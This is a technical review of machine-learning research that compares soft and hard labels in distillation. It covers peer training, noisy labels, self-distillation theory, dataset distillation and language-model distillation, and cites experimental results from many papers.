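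The main test of codistillation used a language model trained on web text. Increasing the number of processors training a single model from 128 to 256 brought no further gain. In codistillation, two groups of 128 processors each trained their own copy of the model, and each copy also learned from the other's predictions. This reached the single model's best error in half as many steps. On ImageNet, codistillation reached 75% accuracy after 5,250 steps instead of 7,250.

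Each group computed its targets with a saved copy of the other's model, updated from time to time, so the predictions it learned from were often out of date. Copies up to 50 steps old did no noticeable harm, and waiting 100 or 250 steps slowed learning only slightly. Old gradients are much more harmful than old predictions. A gradient applies to particular weights, and two networks can compute the same thing with quite different weights, whereas a predicted probability for the word "cat" means the same in both. *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (2020) describes the aim as models that represent the same function without necessarily having the same parameters.

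Anil and colleagues ran two further tests that help explain the gain. In the first, they replaced the peer's predictions with equal probabilities for every word, or with each word's overall frequency. Codistillation did better than both, so softer targets alone did not account for its advantage. In the second, they trained both groups on the same text. Codistillation was then only slightly better than ordinary training, but it was much better when each group had different text. Most of what each model learned from its peer therefore came from text it had not seen itself.

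Codistillation also made results more repeatable. When Anil and colleagues retrained a network that predicts clicks on advertisements, its predicted probabilities changed by an average of 0.029. With codistillation, the average change was 0.019, slightly less than the 0.022 from averaging the predictions of two separate networks.

### Choosing examples for a peer

A peer can also help without supplying any labels. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks on data in which some labels are wrong. Neural networks tend to learn correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later, so early in training a high loss often means the label is wrong. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its loss is lowest, and its peer trains on them using the labels in the dataset.

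Both networks start by using every example. Over the first ten passes through the data, the share they discard rises steadily until it equals the share of wrong labels, which Han and colleagues assume is known.

A network that chooses its own training examples is prone to confirmation bias. Han and colleagues compare the exchange of examples between two networks to students checking one another's exam papers. If one network selects an example with a wrong label, that example may still have a high loss in the other network, which can then leave it out of its own selection.

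They tested this by changing labels at random. In the "paired" version, every wrong label for a class is the same other class, as if people kept confusing two similar things. In the "spread" version, the wrong labels are divided evenly among the other classes. The table gives test accuracy, and its single-network column shows results for the version of MentorNet that selects its own examples.

| Wrong labels | Dataset | No selection | One network selects | Peers select |
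|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, paired | MNIST | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| 45%, paired | CIFAR-10 | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| 45%, paired | CIFAR-100 | 32.0% | 31.6% | 34.8% |
| 50%, spread | CIFAR-10 | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 20%, spread | CIFAR-10 | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |

On CIFAR-10, using a peer raised accuracy by 14.5 points when the label errors were paired and by no more than 3 points when they were spread across classes. Paired errors form a consistent pattern that a network can easily learn, so a network that selects its own examples is more likely to reinforce them.

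Selecting examples is not always the best way to handle wrong labels. With 20% of labels wrong on CIFAR-10, a method that estimates how often each class is mistaken for each other class reached 84.6% accuracy, ahead of co-teaching. Co-teaching's accuracy also depends heavily on how many examples it discards. On MNIST with 45% paired errors, accuracy was 87.6% when the share discarded equaled the share of wrong labels, 97.9% when it was 1.25 times that share, and 69.5% when it was 1.5 times.

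### Peers without true labels

Without the true-label term, the gradient of the Deep Mutual Learning loss with respect to the first network's logits is p₁ − p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' predicted probabilities. The gradient is zero whenever the two predictions match, whether they favour the right class, a wrong class or no class at all. Soft labels between peers can therefore make the networks agree, but this loss has no term that moves them towards the correct answer.

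*Mutual Mean-Teaching* (Ge, Chen and Li, 2020) uses clustering to make up for missing true labels. The task is again to recognise pedestrians, with labelled photographs from one set of cameras and unlabelled ones from another. Two networks first learn from the labelled photographs. A clustering algorithm then sorts the unlabelled ones into, say, 500 groups according to the networks' features, and each photograph's group number becomes its hard pseudo-label. The algorithm regroups the photographs after every pass through the data.

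Many of these groups mix different people or split one person in two. Each network therefore also trains on soft labels from its peer. These come from a running average of the peer's weights, as in Mean Teacher, which makes the two networks less likely to copy each other's latest mistakes. Hard and soft labels have equal weight in the classification loss. A second loss, which compares distances between photographs, also uses both kinds of label.

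Ge and colleagues measured the effect of each part by removing it. The table gives mean average precision for a ResNet-50. "Duke to Market" means the labelled photographs came from the DukeMTMC-reID dataset and the unlabelled ones from Market-1501.

| Training on the unlabelled photographs | Duke to Market | Market to Duke |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 29.6 |
| Hard cluster labels only | 53.5 | 48.2 |
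| Soft peer labels only | 22.4 | 13.6 |
| Hard labels and soft labels from the peer's current weights | 62.3 | 55.7 |
| Hard labels and soft labels from the network's own averaged weights | 67.5 | 58.2 |
| Hard labels and soft labels from the peer's averaged weights | 71.2 | 63.1 |

Training on the unlabelled photographs with soft peer labels alone made the networks worse than not using those photographs at all. Ge and colleagues explain that at the start, a network usually gives all 500 groups about the same probability. The soft labels are therefore nearly uniform, and two networks that match each other's predictions learn nothing about who is in the photograph. The hard labels are often wrong, but they come from the clustering and not from the networks' predicted probabilities, so they can supply information that those probabilities lack.

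A network can get most of the improvement over hard labels without a peer. On Duke to Market, soft labels from a network's own averaged weights added 14.0 points, and using the peer's averaged weights instead added another 3.7. On Market to Duke, the gains were 10.0 and 4.9 points. With a stronger network design, removing the peer and removing the averaging lowered the score by similar amounts, 3.6 to 4.6 points each.

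Ge and colleagues also tried co-teaching with the same clusters. It scored 65.1 and 55.7 on the two tasks, well above hard labels alone but below their own method.

### Hard labels between peers

Peers can exchange hard labels instead. In *Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Cross Pseudo Supervision*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2021) apply this to segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image. Two networks of the same design start with the same pretrained weights but different random weights in their final layers. Each network trains on true labels for some of the images and on the other network's argmax label for every pixel, with no confidence threshold.

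When the two networks predict the same class, training on each other's argmax labels makes both more confident, whether or not they are right, just as self-training does. When they predict different classes, the training moves each network towards the other's answer.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues compared these hard labels with a method that makes the networks' probabilities match. They used everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC and street scenes from Cityscapes, with true labels for one-eighth of the images. They scored both methods by mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, averaged over the classes.

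| Dataset and network | True labels only | Matching probabilities | Hard peer labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, ResNet-50 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| PASCAL VOC, ResNet-101 | 72.2 | 74.0 | 75.9 |
| Cityscapes, ResNet-50 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 74.4 |
| Cityscapes, ResNet-101 | 72.2 | 73.8 | 75.7 |

Hard labels led by about two points every time, but the hard version used cross-entropy, while the soft version used the squared difference between probabilities. Some of the lead may therefore come from the loss, because squared error gives a very weak gradient when a network is confidently wrong. Suppose one network gives 0.98 to "cat" and 0.01 each to "dog" and "car", while its peer gives 0.98 to "dog" and 0.01 to each of the others. The peer's soft label produces a gradient of 0.97 on the cat logit with cross-entropy, but only about 0.06 with squared error.

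The value of the second network is clearer. On PASCAL VOC with a ResNet-50, Chen, Yuan and colleagues also trained a single network on its own argmax labels:

| Images with true labels | Own hard labels | Peer's hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| 662 | 59.5 | 68.2 |
| 1,323 | 69.1 | 73.2 |
| 2,646 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| 5,291 | 75.2 | 75.9 |

With 1,323 labelled images, training on the network's own labels gave a slightly lower score than training on true labels alone, while a peer's labels added nearly four points. The peer's advantage was largest when labelled images were scarce. It persisted, but was usually smaller, when both methods also trained on images made by pasting part of one photograph into another.

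This single network was a weak baseline because it relabelled the images at every step with the weights it was training. Classic self-training labels images only after a full round of training. With a ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC, classic self-training scored 74.5 with 2,646 labelled images and 76.0 with 5,291, slightly more than peer training. It also took longer, and Chen, Yuan and colleagues found that peer training scored higher when given a comparable number of passes through the data. The two methods combined scored higher than either alone.

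### How peers become too alike

Each time networks exchange labels, they become more alike and have less to learn from each other. Their agreement can rise because the pseudo-labels have become more accurate or because the networks have adopted each other's mistakes. Chen, Yuan and colleagues found that their networks agreed on few pixels early in training and on many more later, which they took as a sign that the pseudo-labels had become more accurate.

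*Conservative-Progressive Collaborative Learning for Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports that its two networks agreed on more than 97% of pixels late in training. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions. To agree on 97%, their errors would need a correlation of about 0.83, and 8.8% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. Keeping only those answers would barely improve on the 10% error rate of one model alone.

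Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, found that the two networks in co-teaching also become more alike as training continues, until the method amounts to one network choosing its own examples. They therefore train only on examples where the two networks' predictions differ. Many of those examples have wrong labels, so each network still selects the low-loss ones among them for its peer.

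Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Mutual Learning for Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation*, measured how quickly networks that learn from each other converge. They trained pairs of small networks on MNIST with one in 60 images labelled, and tracked the distance between each pair's predictions. When the networks learned directly from each other, the distance fell almost to zero early in training. It fell more slowly when the labels came from copies of the networks whose weights were running averages, and more slowly still when the researchers added noise by switching off random parts of the networks.

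In their segmentation experiments on Cityscapes with one-eighth of the images labelled, training on true labels scored 56.0. Hard labels from averaged peers raised this to 60.1, and adding noise to both the images and the networks raised it to 61.3. Correcting doubtful labels before passing them on added another 1.6 points, but this correction relies on a network's own features and does not need a peer.

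Fan and colleagues keep their networks apart by giving them different labels. One network trains only on pixels where both agree, so its labels are more reliable. The other trains on every pixel. Where the networks disagree, it uses whichever of the two proposed classes causes more disagreement overall, in order to practise the difficult ones. On Cityscapes, again with one-eighth of the images labelled, they compared this with giving both networks the same kind of label:

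| Labels | Without confidence weights | With confidence weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks use agreed pixels | 71.6 | 73.9 |
| Both networks use all pixels | 72.5 | 74.2 |
| One network uses each kind | 73.6 | 74.6 |

The mixed arrangement was best, but its lead shrank to less than half a point once uncertain pixels had less weight in the loss. Its total gain over true labels alone was 6.0 points. Chen, Yuan and colleagues gained 6.3 points on the same task by simply exchanging hard labels and using similar pasted images, although they started from a stronger baseline.

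Networks of different designs are closer to Blum and Mitchell's original idea, because they tend to use different features of the same image. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues paired a convolutional network, which works mainly from local detail, with a transformer, which relates distant parts of the image more easily. The convolutional network scored 55.9 alone, at best 61.5 with another convolutional network, and 64.0 with the transformer. The transformer scored 59.8 alone, at best 64.2 with another transformer, and 64.4 with the convolutional network.

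The transformer was also more accurate than the convolutional network, so the convolutional network may have benefited from its teacher's accuracy and not only from its different design. The transformer learned as well from the weaker convolutional network as from a second transformer. This suggests that a difference in design can make up for a teacher's lower accuracy, though a lead of 0.2 points is too small to show that it does more.

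## When do soft labels beat hard ones in classification?

A fair test of soft against hard labels keeps the teacher, the examples and the loss the same, and changes only whether the student trains on the teacher's probabilities or its top answer. Tests close to this usually find small differences. Most of the large differences come from experiments that use the dataset's own labels as the hard labels, so only the soft-label student learns from a teacher.

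### Self-distillation with every setting optimised

Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, carry out such a test mathematically. In self-distillation, a teacher model learns from the dataset's labels, then a new student model with the same design learns from the teacher's predictions on the same inputs. The process can repeat.

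Their data has two classes. Each example is a list of N numbers drawn from one of two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and Takanami and colleagues flip each training label with probability θ. The classifier is linear, so it computes a weighted sum of the N numbers, adds a constant and gets a score s. If s is the teacher's score for an example, the student's target is

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−βs))

Here β is the inverse temperature, 1/T. For a score of 0.87, the target is 0.705 at β = 1, about 0.85 at β = 2 and about 0.99 at β = 5. As β grows without limit, the target approaches 1, which is the argmax label, so "hard" means the model's own top answer.

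The result of such a comparison can depend on how well each method is tuned. Takanami and colleagues therefore look for the settings that give the lowest error on new data, namely the penalty on large weights at each stage and, for soft labels, β. This search is affordable because they let N and the number of examples M grow without limit at a fixed ratio α = M/N. The error then depends on only a few quantities. With equally common classes it is

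error = H(m / √(ΔQ))

where m measures how well the weights line up with the direction that separates the clouds, Q is the average squared weight, Δ is the variance of each cloud, and H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x.

The formulas for m and Q come from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, so the paper presents them as "results" rather than theorems, though simulations agreed closely with the formulas.

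Since β can be arbitrarily large, hard labels are a special case of soft ones, so optimised soft labels can never do worse than hard ones. The analysis can therefore only show how much a trainer loses by using hard labels.

Without label noise, there are no wrong labels to correct, so any gain must come from the softness of the targets. In this setting, one round of self-distillation lowered the error rate by less than 0.4 percentage points at every dataset size and variance tested. The gain was largest with little data and low variance. The paper presents this experiment as a test of the logistic model above, but the plotted results are for a version with squared-error loss, in which β has no effect.

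Takanami and colleagues compared soft and hard labels in the logistic model with label noise. Both helped most when many labels were wrong and data was plentiful, and hard labels then gave nearly all of the improvement that soft labels did. Soft labels had a clear relative advantage when few labels were wrong or data was limited, but the total improvement in those cases was small.

### Why removing noise explains most of the benefit

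The paper gives exact formulas for the error when the classes are equally common, the loss is squared error and the weight penalty is very strong. The table shows the results of these formulas for clouds with a variance of 0.5 and 40% wrong labels.

| Examples per dimension (α) | Trained on correct labels | Trained on noisy labels | After one round | After endless rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22.5% | 43.0% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
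| 1 | 12.4% | 35.0% | 27.0% | 15.9% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 17.3% | 10.1% | 8.6% |

With ten examples per dimension, the first model has enough data to average out most of the random label flips. It misclassifies only about 17% of the training examples, although 40% of their labels were wrong, so its student learns from much cleaner labels. An argmax label is enough because correcting a flipped label only requires the right class.

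The benefit is largest for medium-sized datasets. With very little data, the first model is too inaccurate to correct many labels, and with a great deal it is already accurate, so there is less to gain. Too many rounds can do harm. When α is below Δ², which is 0.25 here, endless repetition under this strong penalty reduces the classifier to guessing, but stopping after a few rounds avoids this.

Uneven class sizes cause another problem, because a strong weight penalty shrinks the weights but not the constant term, which can then dominate the score and push most examples into one class. Takanami and colleagues largely solved this by fixing the constant term at its value from the first model.

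Experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs tested these predictions. Networks pretrained on ImageNet turned each photograph into 512 or 2,048 numbers, and only a final linear layer was trained. When 40% of labels were flipped, self-distillation with the smaller network improved performance by about 5% on a medium number of photographs, but made almost no difference on a large number. Hard labels still removed a significant amount of noise, while soft labels became relatively more useful as the number of photographs fell. With no flipped labels, neither soft nor hard labels gave a meaningful improvement.

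Takanami and colleagues chose the settings for this check based on error on the test images, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. The best soft labels were also more extreme than the first model's own probabilities, and so closer to hard labels.

This is strong evidence that self-distillation mainly corrects wrong labels, at least in linear models with two classes. It doesn't rule out a larger role for soft labels in deep networks or with many classes. With two classes, a soft label can convey confidence but not which wrong answers resemble the right one. Information about those resemblances let Hinton and colleagues' student model recognise a digit it had never seen.

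### ImageNet

ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow many more such resemblances, but the two comparisons with a teacher's argmax labels gave opposite results. Soft labels led by 0.3 points in *One Student Knows All Experts Know*, and hard labels led by 1.2 points in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*.

The 0.3-point lead is nearly half of the total gain from distillation with soft labels. The student started with weights taken from its teacher and reached 75.0% without distillation. Soft labels added 0.7 points to this and argmax labels added 0.4, with true labels making up a quarter of the loss in both cases. But 0.3 points is only about 150 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so the difference could be due to chance.

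One possible reason for the result that favours hard labels is that the teacher labels each altered copy of a photograph separately. If a crop leaves out the cat and shows only the sofa, the teacher's top answer can change to "sofa", while the dataset's label remains "cat". This could explain why argmax labels beat the dataset's labels, but not why they beat soft labels, which also change with the crop.

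In a third comparison, the better choice seemed to depend on the images. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), a teacher labels a large pool of unlabelled images, and a student trains on altered copies of them with parts of its network switched off at random. Training on images that the teacher classified confidently helped with both soft and hard pseudo-labels. With images unlike those in ImageNet, hard labels could lower accuracy, while soft labels were safer. If no class fits an image and the teacher spreads its probability over dozens of them, a soft label keeps that spread, whereas a hard label assigns all the probability to the top class.

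The random alterations keep the student from simply matching its teacher. Accuracy fell when the researchers applied the same kinds of alterations to the teacher while it was labelling.

### Classes that change gradually

Hard labels have a theoretical advantage when the classes stay the same but their appearance changes gradually, as cars have over the decades. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar et al., 2020) analyses a model that starts with labelled examples from one period and adapts to later periods without new true labels. At each step, the model labels the next period's examples with its top answer, −1 or 1, and a new model trains on those hard labels.

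Suppose each example is a single number and the two classes start at −2 and +2, with the boundary at 0. Each period, both classes move up by 1. A model's own soft labels give it no gradient, so the boundary can stay at 0. After three periods, the lower class has reached +1 and is on the wrong side of the boundary.

Several boundaries can fit the hard labels equally well, and a suitable penalty on large weights favors the one midway between the classes. After one period the classes are at −1 and +3. The old boundary still labels both correctly, and training on those labels moves the boundary to 1. It moves to 2 in the next period and to 3 in the one after, staying midway between the classes.

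Besides hard labels, the guarantee requires the weight penalty and a loss that limits how much any one example can count. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which a common loss without this limit produces a model that gets every example wrong after two steps, even with unlimited data.

Hard labels are not always necessary either. The argument against soft labels applies when nothing else makes the student differ from its teacher. In Noisy Student, altered images make it differ, and in Takanami and colleagues' model, changes in the weight penalty do. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023), a later theoretical study, treats converting to hard labels as a small, optional change to the loss.

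### Very small training sets

The largest advantage for soft labels appears in research on dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic examples per class. In *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024) asked how much of distillation's success came from the labels rather than the synthetic images. They picked real photographs at random and labelled them with the predictions of a network trained on the full dataset. On ImageNet, this did about as well as a leading method that uses synthetic images.

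Here "hard" means the dataset's own label. The table gives test accuracy on TinyImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes.

| Photographs per class | Hard labels | One expert's soft labels | Ten experts' averaged soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 27.2% | 30.1% |
| 50 | 20.7% | 35.6% | 39.3% |

Training on 50 photographs per class with averaged soft labels matched the 38.5% accuracy that a network of the same design reached when trained on the whole dataset. On full-size ImageNet photographs, soft labels raised accuracy from 3.9% to 23.9% with 10 photographs per class, and from 37.8% to 56.8% with 200. Curves that Qin and colleagues fitted to the TinyImageNet results imply that soft labels improve accuracy about as much as having six times as many photographs.

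Only the students trained on soft labels had a teacher, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using soft rather than hard labels. But the teacher's argmax labels would probably have added nothing to the dataset's labels, as with Lanzillotta and colleagues' students, so most of the 20-point gain must have come from the probabilities of the other classes.

A second experiment supports this by changing only the label. Qin and colleagues took an early version of the expert, with 11% accuracy, and varied how many of its highest probabilities they kept for each photograph. A student needed about 10 photographs per class to match the expert when trained on all 200 probabilities, and about 40 when trained on only the top 32. They did not rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which may account for part of the difference.

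The best expert also depended on the amount of data. With one photograph per class, it was a version from early in training with 19.2% accuracy, and with 50 per class, it was a later version with 38.1%. In one example, the early expert's top prediction for a German shepherd was "bison", with a probability of only 2%. A hard label from that prediction would have been wrong, but the full distribution still gave the student information about which classes look alike. Raising a later expert's temperature made its labels softer, but not as useful as those of the best early expert.

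*Grounding and Enhancing Informativeness and Utility in Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on photographs of dog breeds. With one image per class, soft labels from the teacher after its tenth pass through the data worked better than the finished teacher's sharper labels, but with 10 or more images per class, the reverse was true.

Other work on distilled datasets also favours soft labels. *X-AVDD* (2026) tested small sets of video and sound from musical performances. With 20 examples per class, accuracy was 61.2% with hard labels alone and 74.1% with hard and soft labels together. *Pool-Select-Refine for Allocation-Aware Generative Dataset Distillation* (2026) reports that soft labels matched or beat hard ones at every size of image set. According to its text, the gains were consistent for medium and large sets, but according to a caption, the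 advantage was greatest for small ones.

More data can reverse the result if the teacher is weak. As Qin and colleagues added photographs, students trained on the dataset's labels overtook those trained on the 11% expert's soft labels. The bias-variance account predicts this for a biased teacher.

### When there is little room to store soft labels

Soft labels take up much more space than hard ones. A hard label is one number, but a soft label for ImageNet has 1,000. Some methods store a separate soft label for each altered copy of an image, and one method that Qin and colleagues examined uses 300 copies. At two bytes per probability, that is 600 kilobytes of labels for each image. According to *Hard Labels In!*, such labels can need 30 to 40 times as much storage as the images.

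Storing soft labels for fewer crops of each image saves space, but Cui, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that it causes a problem they call local semantic drift. A close crop of a cat may look more like a rabbit, so the teacher's label favors rabbit. A few misleading labels matter little among hundreds of crops per image, but when there are only a handful, the student sees the same misleading labels repeatedly.

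Their solution is to train on soft labels, switch to hard labels for a middle stage, and then return to soft ones. The hard labels are the original classes, so every crop of the cat is still labeled "cat". This schedule reduced label storage by up to 100 times and substantially improved accuracy on benchmarks such as ImageNet. The result supports adding true labels, but not replacing soft labels with the teacher's argmax, which would label the misleading crop "rabbit" and make the drift worse.

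### Teachers that make mistakes

True labels can correct a teacher's mistakes as well as misleading crops. Ji and Zhu (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks*, analyse how much weight they should have. Their loss gives a share ρ to the teacher's soft label and the remaining 1 − ρ to the true label. At a temperature of 1, the student's best prediction for a training example is

p = ρq + (1 − ρ)y

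where q is the teacher's probability for a class and y is 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are two classes and true labels have a weight of 0.1. If the teacher gives the right class 0.45, the student learns to give it 0.505 and gets the example right. If the teacher gives it 0.2, the student gives it 0.28 and is still wrong. A small share of true labels therefore reverses only near misses, though it makes every mistake less severe. A weight of at least one half, as in Deep Mutual Learning, rules out such mistakes on the training examples.

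Correcting the teacher with true labels also creates a jump in the targets at the boundary between two classes. For similar images on either side of the boundary, the teacher's probabilities may be 0.49 and 0.51, but with a true-label weight of 0.1, the targets become about 0.44 and 0.56. Ji and Zhu show that such a jump makes the target harder to learn, so the student needs more data. If the teacher makes no mistakes, soft labels alone are best.

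In experiments with imperfect teachers, on artificial data and on CIFAR-10, adding a small share of true labels gave better results than using soft labels alone. In the analysis, this benefit disappeared at about the point where the teacher became more accurate than the best student trained on true labels. The theory treats networks as infinitely wide, so it may not give the right proportions of true and soft labels for ordinary networks.

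A teacher that is wrong most of the time can still train an accurate student through its soft labels. In *Learning From Biased Soft Labels*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2023) built teachers with less than 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 whose students reached about 90%, compared with 95.29% from training on true labels. They deliberately trained the teachers to keep the right class among their top few predictions without ranking it first, and to fill the other top places with random wrong classes.

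Yuan and colleagues explain the students' success with two quantities. The unreliability η is the probability that the right class is missing from the teacher's top k classes. The ambiguity γ is the highest probability that any particular wrong class appears among them. Their main theorem requires η + γ < 1, which means the right class must appear in the top k more often than any given wrong one. A student trained on enough similar images can then learn which class the teacher's lists have in common.

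They also tested labels that no network had produced, each dividing its probability equally among a set of possible classes:

| Right class missing (η) | Each wrong class included (γ) | Student accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 93.98% |
| 50% | 10% | 91.94% |
| 10% | 50% | 85.11% |
| 50% | 50% | 77.95% |

Leaving out the right class half the time did less damage than including each wrong class half the time. A teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its soft labels will work, as Menon and colleagues also found.

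These experiments do not show that soft labels are essential. If a teacher is right 28% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other nine classes, it picks each wrong class only 8% of the time, so a student might learn from its hard (argmax) labels too. The bad teachers also needed training on true labels to keep the right class near the top of their predictions. A teacher that is bad because it lacks good labels may make more consistent mistakes, which are much harder for a student to detect. In Mutual Mean-Teaching, for example, soft peer labels alone made the networks worse.

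### Which label suits which conditions

The evidence favours different labels under different conditions:

| Condition | Favoured label | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many wrong labels in the dataset, enough data to correct them | The model's own labels, with soft and argmax nearly equal | Moderate: a non-rigorous analysis of linear models and a small test on photographs |
| Few wrong labels, plenty of data | No consistent winner between soft and argmax | Moderate: the same analysis, and two ImageNet comparisons that disagree |
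| Very few examples per class | Soft, by a wide margin over true | Strong for images, but with little direct testing of argmax labels |
| Weak teacher, plenty of correctly labelled data | True | Moderate: one experiment that agrees with theory |
| Fairly good teacher that makes some mistakes | Soft with a small share of true | Moderate: theory for very wide networks and two experiments |
| Teacher usually wrong, but with the right class in its top few | True if available, otherwise soft | Weak: researchers used true labels to build the teachers |
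| Classes that change gradually, no new true labels | Argmax | Moderate in theory, but only if nothing else makes the student differ from its teacher |
| Unlabelled images unlike the training classes | Soft | Weak: one comparison |
| Room for only a few soft labels per image | Soft, with true labels in the middle of training | Moderate: large benchmarks, but one research group |

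## Should a language model be distilled from probabilities or from sampled text?

Distilling a language model involves choosing where the training text comes from and what kind of label the teacher provides. The teacher's owner may limit these choices, because many of the strongest models are available only through services that return text.

### Three arrangements

In the table, p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities given a prefix (the prompt and the text so far), and y is the token the teacher generated.

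| Arrangement | Who writes the text | Loss at each position | What the trainer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities on fixed text | A person or the teacher, in advance | KL(p_T‖p_S) | The teacher's probabilities at every position |
| Training on the teacher's text | The teacher, in advance | −log p_S(y) | Only the text |
| On-policy distillation | The student, during training | Usually KL(p_S‖p_T) | A running teacher that scores the student's text |

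The first and third arrangements usually require both models to have the same vocabulary. If the teacher returns only text, only the second arrangement is possible, and only with hard labels.

Kim and Rush introduced the second arrangement for translation. Their best student ran ten times as fast as its teacher with little loss in quality. It also beat a model trained without distillation by 4.2 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when both generated the most probable word at each step. With a search through several candidate translations, its lead was 1.7 points. The teacher's translations resemble argmax labels because it searched for its most probable sentence. Work on large language models more often uses sampled text.

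On-policy distillation can compare the two models' full distributions, but many implementations use only the token that the student wrote. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, describe this version as a kind of reinforcement learning in which each token earns the reward

r = log p_T(token) − log p_S(token)

Suppose the student gives "cat", "dog" and "car" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The student's rewards for writing those words are then 0.34, −0.15 and −1.74. The average reward, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.219, which is minus the reverse KL divergence between the two distributions. The teacher needs to supply only one number per token, but the signal is noisier.

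### Storing the teacher's probabilities

Running a large teacher throughout a student's training takes a lot of computation. If the training text is fixed, the trainer can run the teacher once, store its probabilities and reuse them for several students. But *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that storing the full distributions for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 models. This assumes one byte for each of about 128,000 possible tokens at every position.

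The obvious economy is to keep only the K most probable tokens, but this biases the student. If t is the teacher's probability for a token, p is the student's, and S is the total probability of the tokens kept, the gradient for a kept token becomes

S · p − t

This is zero when p = t/S, so the student learns to give each kept token more probability than the teacher does, and to give the others none. If a trainer keeps only "cat" and "dog" from the example above, S is 0.965 and the student learns (0.731, 0.269, 0). If the kept tokens hold only 80% of the probability, the student learns to give each of them 25% more probability than the teacher does.

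Anshumann and colleagues instead sample several labels at each position and use their frequencies as the target, which is noisy but unbiased. The table shows the student's cross-entropy on ordinary text under each of the two methods, for a student with 300 million parameters and a teacher with 3 billion. For comparison, the student's cross-entropy was 2.81 after training on the text alone and 2.75 with the teacher's full distribution.

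| Tokens kept per position | Most probable tokens | Tokens drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.96 | 2.75 |
| 12 | 2.87 | 2.75 |
| 25 | 2.82 | 2.75 |
| 57 | 2.79 | 2.74 |
| 300 | 2.76 | Not tested |

About twelve random tokens, or 0.01% of the vocabulary, therefore did as well as the whole distribution, while keeping the top twelve was worse than having no teacher. A larger student with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern in its loss, but the bias from keeping only the top twelve hurt its answers less than its probabilities. On tests of general ability, it scored 56.6 with the top twelve tokens, 55.6 with no teacher, and 57.5 with either random tokens or the full distribution.

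Stored labels also made training 1.7 to 2.6 times faster than running the teacher alongside the student. On-policy distillation can't use them, because the student keeps writing new text. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a system that can still reduce the data the teacher sends by requesting scores for only some tokens. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains that the right tokens to keep are the teacher's most probable ones for forward KL and the student's for reverse KL.

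The direction of the KL divergence also matters for fixed text. In Anshumann and colleagues' tests with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the loss was 2.75 with forward KL and 3.37 with reverse KL.

### Exposure bias

A student trained on its teacher's text sees only prefixes that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. In the example above, it would write "The animal asleep on the sofa is a car" 20% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the teacher. That prefix was rare in the student's training, so the student is more likely to make another mistake when continuing it. Small differences add up over a long answer. If a student departs from what its teacher might write at 1% of positions, 63% of its 100-token answers contain at least one departure.

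Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, define exposure bias as the difference between two errors. Both are the average divergence between teacher and student, but one uses prefixes written by the student and the other uses prefixes written by the teacher:

error on the student's prefixes = error on the teacher's prefixes + exposure bias

The first term on the right is the training fit. A change in training that worsens the fit can still produce a better student if it reduces exposure bias by more.

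### Mixing hard and soft labels

Wang and colleagues report that adding hard labels to soft ones does exactly this. Their teachers first wrote answers to between about 50,000 and 157,000 prompts, depending on the subject. At each position, the soft label was the teacher's full distribution and the hard label was the token it had actually written. The mixed loss is

λ · soft loss + (1 − λ) · hard loss

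They tested seven main pairs of models. The table gives average accuracy on benchmarks of general reasoning, mathematics or programming. The soft-label results use forward KL.

| Teacher and student (parameters) | Subject | Hard | Soft | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 0.5B | General | 24.8 | 31.2 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 1.5B | General | 42.8 | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 3B | General | 52.5 | 51.9 | 55.2 |
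| Llama 3, 8B to 1B | General | 16.4 | 23.3 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4B to 1B | General | 11.2 | 14.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B to 1.5B | Mathematics | 52.4 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
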